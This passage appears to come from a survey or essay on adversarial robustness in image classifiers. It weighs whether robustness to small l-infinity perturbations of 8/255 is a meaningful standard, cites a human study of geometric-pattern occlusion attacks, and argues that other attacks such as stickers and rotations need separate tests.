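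Other threat models can allow large changes to an image while keeping its label clear. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests one in which geometric patterns partly cover the image. Six people classified 25 images at each level of difficulty, choosing among ten classes, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level, although the same patterns had fooled some of the networks especially often. The small samples leave some uncertainty, but this attack seems to preserve labels at least as well as l-infinity changes of 8/255.

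Defenders of l-infinity balls reply that no one can specify exactly which images look alike to people, so any precise test needs a simpler substitute. Mangal and colleagues call robustness to small changes a minimal requirement and a foundation for robustness to other attacks. Croce and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient. They also list benefits unrelated to security, such as better adaptation to new tasks and gradients that are easier for people to interpret.

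The minimal-requirement argument, which Carlini and colleagues had also made, is a persuasive reason to reject fragile networks. But a high score at 8/255 is little evidence of robustness to other attacks, such as stickers and rotations, which need separate tests. Anyone choosing a network for a particular use should therefore first consider what an attacker could do in that setting, and may need to test a different radius or a different kind of change.
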